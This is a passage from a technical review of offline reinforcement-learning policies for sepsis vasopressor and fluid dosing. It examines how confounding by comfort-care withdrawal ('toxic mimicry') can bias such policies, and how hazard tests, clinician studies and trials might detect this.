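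The actual weights are harder to predict because the network fits a bell curve to the doses and uses the curve's height as the likelihood, and that height depends on the units. In the 5% example, if a full dose is 0.30, fluid is ignored and the curve is fitted exactly, withdrawal has about 76% of the total weight. Writing the same dose as 3.0 in smaller units lowers that share to about 24%. Ren and Liao acknowledge that they did not systematically test other clipping limits or the effect of a poorly fitting likelihood model.

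Giving withdrawal more weight may make HCT-RL less likely to recommend it. The weights enter only the critic's prediction error, and the critic estimates a separate value for each dose. In the invented group of 100 patients with severe lactate, all 40 in comfort care died without the drug, while 45 of the 60 on a dose of 0.30 survived. Giving the 40 more weight makes the critic fit their deaths more closely, so it should rate stopping the drug as worse, which is the opposite of the mechanism that Ren and Liao describe.

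The resulting estimate would still be biased, because the weights can't separate the effect of stopping the drug from the effect of already dying. Everyone with the same recorded state and dose gets the same weight, so in an average of their outcomes *yᵢ* the weight cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_i w(z,a)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(z,a)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

Survival in the example remains 75% on a dose of 0.30 and 0% on no drug, regardless of the weights. Correcting for comfort care would require the likelihood of each dose given both the recorded state and the patient's code status. Among patients off the drug, those in comfort care would then have a weight near 1, and any under full treatment would have a large weight. If the records contain no fully treated patients off the drug, even these weights could not correct for comfort care.

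### What conservative Q-learning penalises

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses the unreliable estimates for rare doses. It lowers the estimated value of doses the policy might choose and raises the estimated value of doses clinicians chose. Suppose two doses are possible and their estimates are equal. With the penalty weight α set to 1, CQL pushes each estimate down by 0.5 and up by that dose's share of the records. If 95% of patients received one dose and 5% received the other, the common dose gets a net upward push of 0.45 and the rare dose gets a net downward push of the same size.

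CQL's push on a dose's estimated value depends on how often clinicians gave that dose, whatever their reason. Ren and Liao say CQL prevents HCT-RL from overestimating strategies that reduce the dose. That is plausible where clinicians withdrew treatment from few patients. If they withdrew it from 40%, the downward push on stopping is only 0.1. If they withdrew it from 80%, CQL raises the estimate for stopping and lowers the one for restarting the drug, which would make the policy less likely to restart it when a patient's shock has returned.

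CQL also conflicts with the weights, because it lowers the estimated values of rare doses while the weights make the critic fit the outcomes of those doses more closely. When 5% of patients have their treatment withdrawn, the normalised weight for withdrawal is 6.7, so the same CQL penalty lowers its estimated value only about 15% as much as it would without weights.

Nambiar and colleagues used a similar combination for the opposite purpose, to make CQL recommend rare treatments more readily. They sampled records of those treatments more often during training and showed mathematically that this makes CQL less conservative about them. Resampling doesn't change the probability of each next state for a given state and treatment. So it can't remove a hidden confounder either, because patients who stopped the drug would still have the same outcomes.

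### Counting non-zero doses 21 times

The imitation term offers a simpler explanation for HCT-RL's audit results. When each non-zero dose counts 21 times, the predicted dose moves from the average over all patients towards the average among those who received the drug. The table applies this to the invented groups from earlier sections:

| Patients | Ordinary average | Non-zero doses counted 21 times |
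|---|---|---|
| Moderate lactate: 95 on 0.20, 5 on none | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Severe lactate: 60 on 0.30, 40 on none | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Last dose zero, moderate lactate: 95 start at 0.10, 5 on none | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Last dose zero, severe lactate: 20 start at 0.20, 80 on none | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Counting non-zero doses more heavily turns a slight fall in dose into a clear rise, both in the first two rows and in the last two, where the model knows the patient's previous dose. On these figures, even a model like MedDT could pass the lactate test if its training counted each non-zero dose 21 times. It would not need a critic or a likelihood model, and past doses would not have to be hidden.

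The drawback is that the imitation term also gives less weight to zero doses in patients who don't need the drug. If 90 of 100 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 10 receive 0.10, the ordinary average dose is 0.01 and the weighted average is 0.07. Neither the lactate test nor the blood-pressure test would penalise this overtreatment, since both measure how the dose changes, not its level.

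How strongly this applies to the vasopressor depends on whether the 0.01 threshold applies separately to the fluid dose and the vasopressor dose in each action, which Ren and Liao don't specify. If any fluid makes the whole action count 21 times, a patient who received fluid but no vasopressor would have full influence, and the push towards higher vasopressor doses would be weaker. About 91% of the patients in Fatemi and colleagues' data received fluid at some point, compared with 29% who received a vasopressor.

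Ren and Liao report no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. The most informative ablation would be to train HCT-RL with zero and non-zero doses counted equally. If its dose still rose with lactate, the other parts would explain more of that pattern. They could also train MedDT with the 21-fold count and change nothing else. Until someone runs such tests, HCT-RL's results are weak evidence for the theory behind its design. Hiding past doses also has clinical drawbacks.

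### Staying where the records have data

CQL discourages rare doses, but a series of common doses can still lead to a condition that few patients in the records reached. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this. It uses a "guardian" that estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and dose, and classes the most thinly covered combinations as outside the data.

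Training takes place in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records. The policy has to satisfy several limits while it maximizes reward:

$$\max_\pi\ V_{\text{reward}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{outside}}\le c_0,\quad V_{\text{oxygen}}\le c_1,\quad V_{\text{urine}}\le c_2$$

Each *V* is an expected total over a patient's stay, with later blocks weighted slightly less. The reward in each block is 1 divided by the organ-failure score. *V*outside counts steps outside the data, and the other two count breaches of clinical limits, which require oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

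Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. They measured each policy's agreement with clinicians, its estimated mortality, and how often it increased treatment when a patient deteriorated. The last measure is similar to what the 2026 audit examined.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Increases treatment on deterioration | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
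| CQL | 79% | 13% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 31% | 5.53% |
| Simulator and clinical limits, no guardian | Almost none | 50% | Not available |
| Simulator, clinical limits and guardian | 55% | 45% | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% |

Without the guardian, the policy trained in the simulator drifted far from anything clinicians did. The guardian corrected this, but a fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% is as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's estimated gain. Yan and colleagues also use a nearest-neighbour model to evaluate policies, so a fault in how such models represent patients could affect both the training and the score. They do not report how often clinicians increased treatment, so there is no benchmark for the 45%.

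Comfort-care records would probably count as supported. Yan and colleagues treat staying within the data as a stand-in for clinical knowledge, because the data reflect accepted practice. Withdrawing treatment is also accepted practice, but only for patients whose goals of care have changed. The guardian measures how common a combination is and has no information about those goals. If it excluded the rarest 1% of records and comfort-care blocks made up 2%, at least half of those blocks would still count as supported.

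The choice of inputs makes the problem worse. The 13 state variables include consciousness, oxygen levels and urine output but omit blood pressure and lactate. A patient in shock and a more stable patient with failing kidneys can therefore look alike. Most patients receive no vasopressor, so "no vasopressor" will often appear well supported for both.

The clinical limits offer better protection. If the simulator learned from dying patients that urine output and oxygen levels fall after doctors stop norepinephrine, the limits would favor continuing it. However, the limits apply to an average over all patients, so good results in many stable patients could offset breaches in a few very sick ones. The reward could also favor stopping the drug. If stopping it lowered the organ-failure score from 10 to 8, the reward for that block would rise by a quarter.

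### Learning from deaths which treatments to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues don't try to find the best treatment. They look for treatments that lead to a "dead-end", a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. Their method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The resulting value *Q*D(*s*, *a*) lies between −1 and 0. If the estimate is correct, −*Q*D is the lowest possible probability of death after treatment *a*, assuming the best care from then on. The safety rule limits how often a policy π may choose that treatment:

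$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

A treatment with at least an 80% chance of leading to death should therefore make up at most 20% of a policy's choices in that state. A second network estimates the chance of reaching recovery, as a check on the first.

The data covered 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the first value fell below −0.25 and the second below 0.75. In the test patients, they flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The test patients included 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, so if each contributed one treatment, these rates would give about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones.

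This method would treat withdrawing treatment as dangerous, because it defines death as the last recorded point for a patient who died. Fatemi and colleagues note that this includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. Each training batch of 64 examples also includes two from a separate pool of non-survivors' final blocks, where withdrawals are likely to be common.

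In the group with severe lactate, all 40 patients off the drug died, so *Q*D for stopping would be −1 and the rule would forbid stopping. A policy that followed the rule could not repeat MedDT's mistake there. But the rule might not identify a good treatment for every patient. The estimate for a dose of 0.30 would be −0.25, right at the red-flag threshold, and the rule would allow that dose at most 75% of the time.

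The same records could also cause a more serious error. If every patient with certain measurements moved to comfort care and died, the method would learn that those measurements mean certain death. Some of those patients might have survived with full treatment, but the records contain no examples of similar patients who received it. A doctor who saw the method's red flag might then give up on a similar patient, whose death would seem to confirm the flag. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use their system on its own to deny treatment, or read a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

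Their own examples show that the two situations are hard to distinguish. One patient's estimated values dropped sharply several hours before the presumed onset of sepsis and never recovered. The notes mention low blood pressure, a need for intubation and a discussion of "comfort measures only". Fatemi and colleagues interpret the notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. But given the notes, such flags may also partly detect, or anticipate, a decision to stop treatment.

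Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag. Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores and estimated values, and fluid and vasopressor doses rose sharply over the preceding 4 to 8 hours. They argue that the two groups were not inherently different and that treatment may have contributed to the deaths. But the groups may still have differed in ways that weren't recorded, such as how much treatment patients wanted, and doctors may have raised the doses in response to a crisis.

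### Allowing for a hidden factor of unknown strength

A further approach accepts that the records omit something and tries to limit the damage. Sensitivity analysis can guide training as well as evaluation, but it needs a bound on the strength of the hidden factor *u*. One common measure of that strength is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for two values of the factor:

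$$\Gamma=\max_{u,u'}\frac{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a\mid s,u)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a\mid s,u')}$$

Researchers can then train a cautious policy to get the best result in the worst case that Γ allows. Comfort care makes it difficult to choose a useful Γ. If doctors stop vasopressors in all comfort-care patients and in 5% of the others, the ratio for stopping is 20. The ratio for increasing the dose has no upper limit, because doctors almost never do that in comfort care. A Γ large enough to include such decisions would leave a very wide range of possible outcomes.

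Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, avoid setting a bound. They train several "world models", each with its own version of the hidden factor, that fit the records about equally well. Where the models disagree about the value of a treatment, the data can't settle which is right. Pace and colleagues measure this disagreement as a variance, *u*D, and subtract it during CQL training:

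$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,u_D(s,a)$$

A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Unlike uncertainty from a small sample, this disagreement doesn't shrink as records accumulate.

Two possible worlds for the group with severe lactate show what this would do:

| World | Survival if all 100 receive 0.30 | Survival if none receives the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden factor: stopping the drug caused the 40 deaths | 75% | 0% |
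| Hidden factor: the 40 would have died anyway, and half of the other 60 would survive without the drug | 45% | 30% |

Both worlds match the records exactly. The gap is 30 percentage points in each column, so both choices receive the same penalty. By CQL's estimates, 0.30 is better by a wide margin, so the policy would continue the drug. The method neither causes nor fixes a problem here, because a policy that weighs outcomes already has reason to avoid stopping the drug. It could help more when the records omit how ill patients were and leaving them untreated looks safer than it is.

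The main test used more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. Pace and colleagues removed known factors, such as age, weight and diagnosis, from the training data and restored them to estimate how well each policy would do. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs:

| Factors hidden | Imitation | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |
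| Age | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 |
| All 14 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |

With all 14 factors hidden, CQL lost 8.9 points and its advantage over plain imitation disappeared. The Delphic method recovered 2.9 of those points. It gave no benefit when nothing was hidden or when the hidden factor had little influence on treatment. These scores are estimated from records, but six clinicians who compared the policies' recommendations without knowing their source also supported the method in confounded settings.

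Unlike the factors in these experiments, comfort care can begin at any point in a stay. The method assigns each stay one fixed hidden factor, which could in principle include the time of a later change. Pace and colleagues also discuss hidden factors drawn anew at each step, but they didn't test them. A move to comfort care fits neither version well because it depends on how the patient has responded to treatment so far.

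A large λ makes the policy cautious about uncertain values, but it could also discourage vasopressors in the people most likely to need them. In a simulation where doctors knew whether patients had diabetes but the training data didn't include it, the disagreement was greatest for vasopressors. In the real data, it was generally highest in the sickest patients. Researchers could test for this effect directly by hiding MIMIC's code-status entries during training, restoring them for evaluation, and checking the recommended doses in the sickest patients under full treatment.

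## Testing whether a policy's recommendations are clinically safe

A woman with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg, a lactate of 6 mmol/L and norepinephrine running at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A man has the same measurements and dose, but he also has advanced cancer and has just chosen comfort care. She needs more norepinephrine, perhaps 0.30, while his doctors are about to stop it.

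A policy that sees only the measurements has to recommend the same dose *d* for both. For any *d* between 0 and 0.30, her dose is too low by 0.30 − *d* and his is too high by *d*:

$$(0.30-d)+d=0.30$$

The total error is the same whatever the dose, so neither a better network nor more records can reduce it. Past doses don't help either, because until his doctors act, both patients have the same treatment history.

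A model that copies recorded doses, trained on the invented group with severe lactate, 40% of them in comfort care, would recommend 0.18 for both patients and undertreat the woman. A model that always raises the dose as lactate rises might recommend 0.30 for both. That dose is right for her but could prolong the man's dying against his wishes. This second model would still pass the lactate test in Ren and Liao's audit, which takes no account of what patients want.

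### What safe decisions require

His case has a simple remedy, which is not to use the system for patients in comfort care. Her case depends on how the developers trained it:

| | Used for everyone | Used only under full treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all records | 0.18 for both | 0.18 for her, no recommendation for him |
| Trained only on records of full treatment | 0.30 for both | 0.30 for her, no recommendation for him |

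Only the combination at the bottom right is safe for both patients, so the developers need the goals of care during training and the hospital needs them during use. A yes-or-no entry may not be enough, because some patients accept the norepinephrine they are already on but don't want a higher dose or a ventilator.

When a patient's goals of care are unknown, the system should hand the decision to a clinician. In an emergency, treatment must continue in the meantime, because full treatment is the usual default until someone decides otherwise. Uncertainty about goals is probably most common among the sickest patients, so a system that hands over too readily would give no advice in the cases where doctors might want it most.

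For patients under full treatment, the recommended dose must also respond sensibly to their condition, even when their combination of measurements is rare in the records. Researchers can check this by altering the policy's inputs and seeing how the dose changes. A safe policy also needs evidence of benefit, because several plausible strategies for septic shock made no difference to survival in trials. Agreement with clinicians can't replace any of these requirements. If clinicians correctly gave two patients different doses, a model that learned the average dose would be wrong for both.

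### Hazard tests of the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician for specific dangerous decisions. The team included Komorowski and other developers of the system. They followed AMLAS, a safety engineering method in which engineers identify what could go wrong where a system will be used, turn each hazard into a requirement, and test the system against those requirements.

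Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians had made these hazardous decisions in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. They defined two of the hazards using central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid, though they concede that it is a poor one.

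| Hazard | Data points at risk | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with MAP below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid, with MAP of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, with normal MAP, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

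The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians made in three of the four categories. For withholding fluid at low pressure, the difference could be due to chance. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079.

That lead of 1,410 depends on every counted decision being a mistake. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some end-of-life patients with untreated low blood pressure remained in the data despite the exclusion rule. They write that these patients inflated the clinicians' count and distorted what the model learned, a concern close to toxic mimicry four years before the term existed. If 9% of the clinicians' decisions in the top row were appropriate comfort care, and the AI Clinician had recommended treatment in all those cases, its lead would come entirely from overtreating people like the man with cancer.

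However, comfort care probably doesn't explain most of the untreated low blood pressure. Clinicians were more likely to leave it untreated in patients with low organ-failure scores and low lactate, whereas dying patients would usually have high values of both. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who otherwise seemed fairly well.

### Retraining with a penalty

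Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records, an amount they chose by trial and error. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' count but only 6% below the original system's.

The size of the penalty may explain why so many remained. If the reward was still plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, a 30-point penalty equals a difference of 15 percentage points in survival, ignoring discounting. The policy would still choose a hazardous dose if the records made it appear to improve survival by more than that. Grouping patients into states, as the original AI Clinician did, weakens the penalty further. If only 10% of the untreated patients in a state had very low blood pressure, the average penalty for giving no treatment there would be 3 points.

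The retrained policy also recommended low vasopressor doses more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. But a decision counts as hazardous only if it gives no vasopressor at all, so even a dose too small to help would avoid the penalty.

They conclude that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance, but the estimated values behind this claim are implausible. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained policy 90 and the clinicians 0. On a scale from -100 to 100, a value of 0 would mean about half the patients died, more than twice the mortality in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data. A value of 99.5 would mean almost everyone survived.

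A fixed limit outside the model would prevent the named hazards more reliably. If the policy recommended no treatment at a pressure of 50, software could block the recommendation and alert a clinician. Festor and colleagues describe blocking an action as a possible safety constraint, but they tested only the penalty. The limit would need to account for the goals of care, or it would raise an alarm for every comfort-care patient whose treatment had rightly stopped.

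### Named hazards and dose trends

The hazard tests use real patients' records and check whether a dose is dangerous at a given blood pressure. The lactate test changes the records and checks only the direction in which treatment moves. The two would judge some hypothetical policies very differently:

| Policy | Hazard tests | Lactate test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the vasopressor from 0.30 to 0.18 as lactate rises, with fluid unchanged | Passes | Fails |
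| Raises treatment with lactate, but gives none when MAP is below 55 | Fails | Passes |
| Raises treatment with lactate, and gives the highest vasopressor dose even when MAP is above 95 | Fails | Passes |
| Gives a vasopressor dose of 0.02 at very low pressure, rising slightly with lactate | Passes | Passes |
| Treats the man in comfort care as if he wanted full treatment | Passes | Passes |

Hazard tests could reveal toxic mimicry if a policy copied a complete stop in treatment. They would probably miss a milder case like MedDT's, in which combined treatment fell by about 15%. The lactate test can detect a gradual fall but does not account for the overall dose level.

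Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking patients with a confirmed plan for full treatment, lowering their blood pressure in the input, and checking that the recommended dose stays within limits set by a panel of clinicians. Repeating this at several realistic lactate levels would show whether the policy recommends too little treatment for patients who look as if they are dying.

Such limits are easier to justify in some areas of medicine than in others. Ren and Liao suggest extending their audit to mechanical ventilation for acute lung injury, where a large randomised trial found that small breaths of 6 mL per kilogram of body weight reduced deaths. A policy that exceeded this volume as a patient's oxygen level fell would contradict that evidence. No comparable evidence supports raising norepinephrine because lactate has risen.

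### How clinicians use the advice

A doctor at the bedside usually knows what the patient wants, and could therefore reject advice to give more norepinephrine to the man with cancer. However, the doctor might not notice that a recommended dose was too low for the woman with pneumonia.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using a version of the AI Clinician retrained on MIMIC-IV. Each clinician thought aloud while assessing four real patients from the database on screen, one without the system's advice and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the advice differed substantially from what doctors usually did. The clinicians could start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

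Clinicians made the same choice as the system for both drugs about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Each figure comes from only 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions and could easily be due to chance. Charts explaining the advice led clinicians to rate it as more useful but didn't noticeably change how often they followed it.

Of the 24 clinicians, seven ignored the system's advice throughout, two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either followed it fully or decided for themselves. The other twelve took some parts and left others, for example by accepting the fluid but delaying the vasopressor. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which the system has no access to.

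The study had no agreed right answers, so it can't show how often clinicians catch a mistake. But one case suggests how toxic mimicry could affect a patient's care by influencing the doctor. A clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor for a woman whose blood pressure was low and falling. The screen showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment for similar patients. The clinician remarked that "very few people would have gone back on pressors" and gave fluid instead. This may well have been the right choice, since most of the senior doctors who saw the case without advice also chose fluid alone. But if many of the similar patients had been in comfort care, the screen would have made withholding the drug look like normal practice for a patient under full treatment.

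### Deliberately unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. In a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. They chose doses, saw advice they believed came from an AI system, and could then revise their choice. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to follow the advice. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe in two of the six cases.

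Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe advice and 29% of the safe advice. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who didn't stop it but asked for a senior or second opinion. In about 6 of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor did neither. The nurse then argued for the unsafe advice in one case per doctor, and persuaded two junior doctors to accept advice they had wanted to stop.

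Stopping the advice didn't always mean that it had no effect. Festor and colleagues measured its influence on the dose as

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

The influence score measures how far a doctor moves from their initial dose toward the recommended one. A doctor who starts at 0.20, sees advice to give 0.80 and settles on 0.26 has moved a tenth of the way, which gives a score of 0.1. The scores for safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. But the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' own, so vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

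These results probably overstate how well doctors would catch toxic mimicry. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this could inflate the proportion that doctors stopped. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which reports on the same experiment, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A recommendation of 0.18 when a patient needs 0.30 would be much harder to notice. The doctors' own initial doses varied widely for the same patient, so a moderately low dose could look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

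Unsafe recommendations would also be rarer in practice than in the simulation. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. After so many unnecessary interventions, doctors might become less inclined to intervene, or abandon the system. The experiment would better test whether human oversight protects against toxic mimicry if it used small, repeated underdoses in deteriorating patients.

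### Moving a policy to other hospitals

Ren and Liao cite *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, a 2025 study by Nauka and colleagues, as independent evidence that models trained in intensive care can perform poorly in new settings. Poor transfer could have causes other than toxic mimicry, because emergency departments also see patients earlier and take different measurements. To isolate the effect of comfort care, researchers would need to know patients' treatment goals in both settings, or compare hospitals that have similar patients but different end-of-life practices.

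In a much larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They developed the rule with 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Each hour, the rule recommends whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines survival with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

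The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the other hospitals, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20, compared with 0.37). When doctors acted as the rule recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when they didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Comfort care could produce a result like this even if vasopressin had no effect. Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin for 200 patients under full treatment and doctors give it to half of them. In each half, 40 of the 100 die. Now add 10 patients for whom the rule also recommends vasopressin, but whose doctors have decided not to escalate treatment. None of them receive it, and all of them die. The odds of death are now 40 to 60 among patients who received vasopressin and 50 to 60 among those who didn't,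 a ratio of 0.80. The real analysis adjusts for recorded severity hour by hour, which would remove some of this bias. But the main article doesn't mention excluding patients in comfort care, and measurements alone can't identify them all.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, and readers can reproduce it. Because death was common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, about 0.90. Inverting it to 1.11 and applying the E-value formula gives

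$$E=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46$$

An unrecorded factor could explain the result if it made both disagreement with the rule and death about 1.5 times as likely. A decision not to escalate care could easily be more strongly linked to both.

One check for confounding compared deaths in odd-numbered and even-numbered time blocks, where following the rule should make no difference. It made no clear difference, but this check could not detect a hidden decision to limit treatment, which would raise the risk in both. Similar results across the hospital datasets are only partly reassuring, because doctors everywhere are less likely to add drugs for patients they expect to die. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

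Other specialists also urged caution. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depended mainly on how severe the sepsis was when doctors started vasopressin, not on the exact timing. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

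OVISS is also a poor test for toxic mimicry. The rule can't recommend stopping a drug, and the study didn't alter patients' measurements to see how the rule's recommendations changed. The rule could have learned not to start vasopressin in patients who look as if they are dying, but an average across all patients wouldn't reveal that. Since it recommends vasopressin so often, overtreatment may be the greater risk.

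### What a trial could detect

OVISS used only past records, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, also recommends prospective tests that measure safety, and treating most algorithms' output as hypotheses until then. Learned treatment policies have reached patients in diabetes care, where Festor and colleagues cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning for blood sugar control. Success in that setting would be little evidence that a policy can safely guide vasopressor use in dying patients.

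A randomised trial in sepsis would avoid much of the confounding in the records, because chance would decide which patients' doctors received the advice. But it could still miss toxic mimicry if the fault affected few people. For the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

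Here *p* is the mortality and *δ* is the difference to detect. If the policy raised mortality by 10 percentage points in 2% of patients, overall mortality would rise by 0.2 points. With a mortality of 30%, the trial would need about 840,000 patients in each group to detect this. If the researchers looked only at the affected patients, and half of those died, 400 in each group would be enough. The trial would still have to enroll about 20,000 patients per group to find them, unless it recruited only patients with severely raised lactate who wanted full treatment.

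Doctors who follow only some of the advice would dilute the effect further. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that partial or delayed acceptance makes a system's effect hard to measure, since a doctor may follow the advice on fluid now and on vasopressors two hours later. A trial could find no harm because doctors ignored the worst recommendations, which would not show that the policy is safe in a hospital where doctors follow the advice more closely.

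Before a trial, a hospital could run the policy on new patients without showing its recommendations to anyone treating them. Every few hours, a clinician would record whether the aim of care was still survival, information the usual model inputs lack. Researchers could then select the patients under full treatment who were getting worse and check whether the policy recommended less support for them. This wouldn't show that the policy improves survival, but it could reveal toxic mimicry without exposing any patient to the advice.
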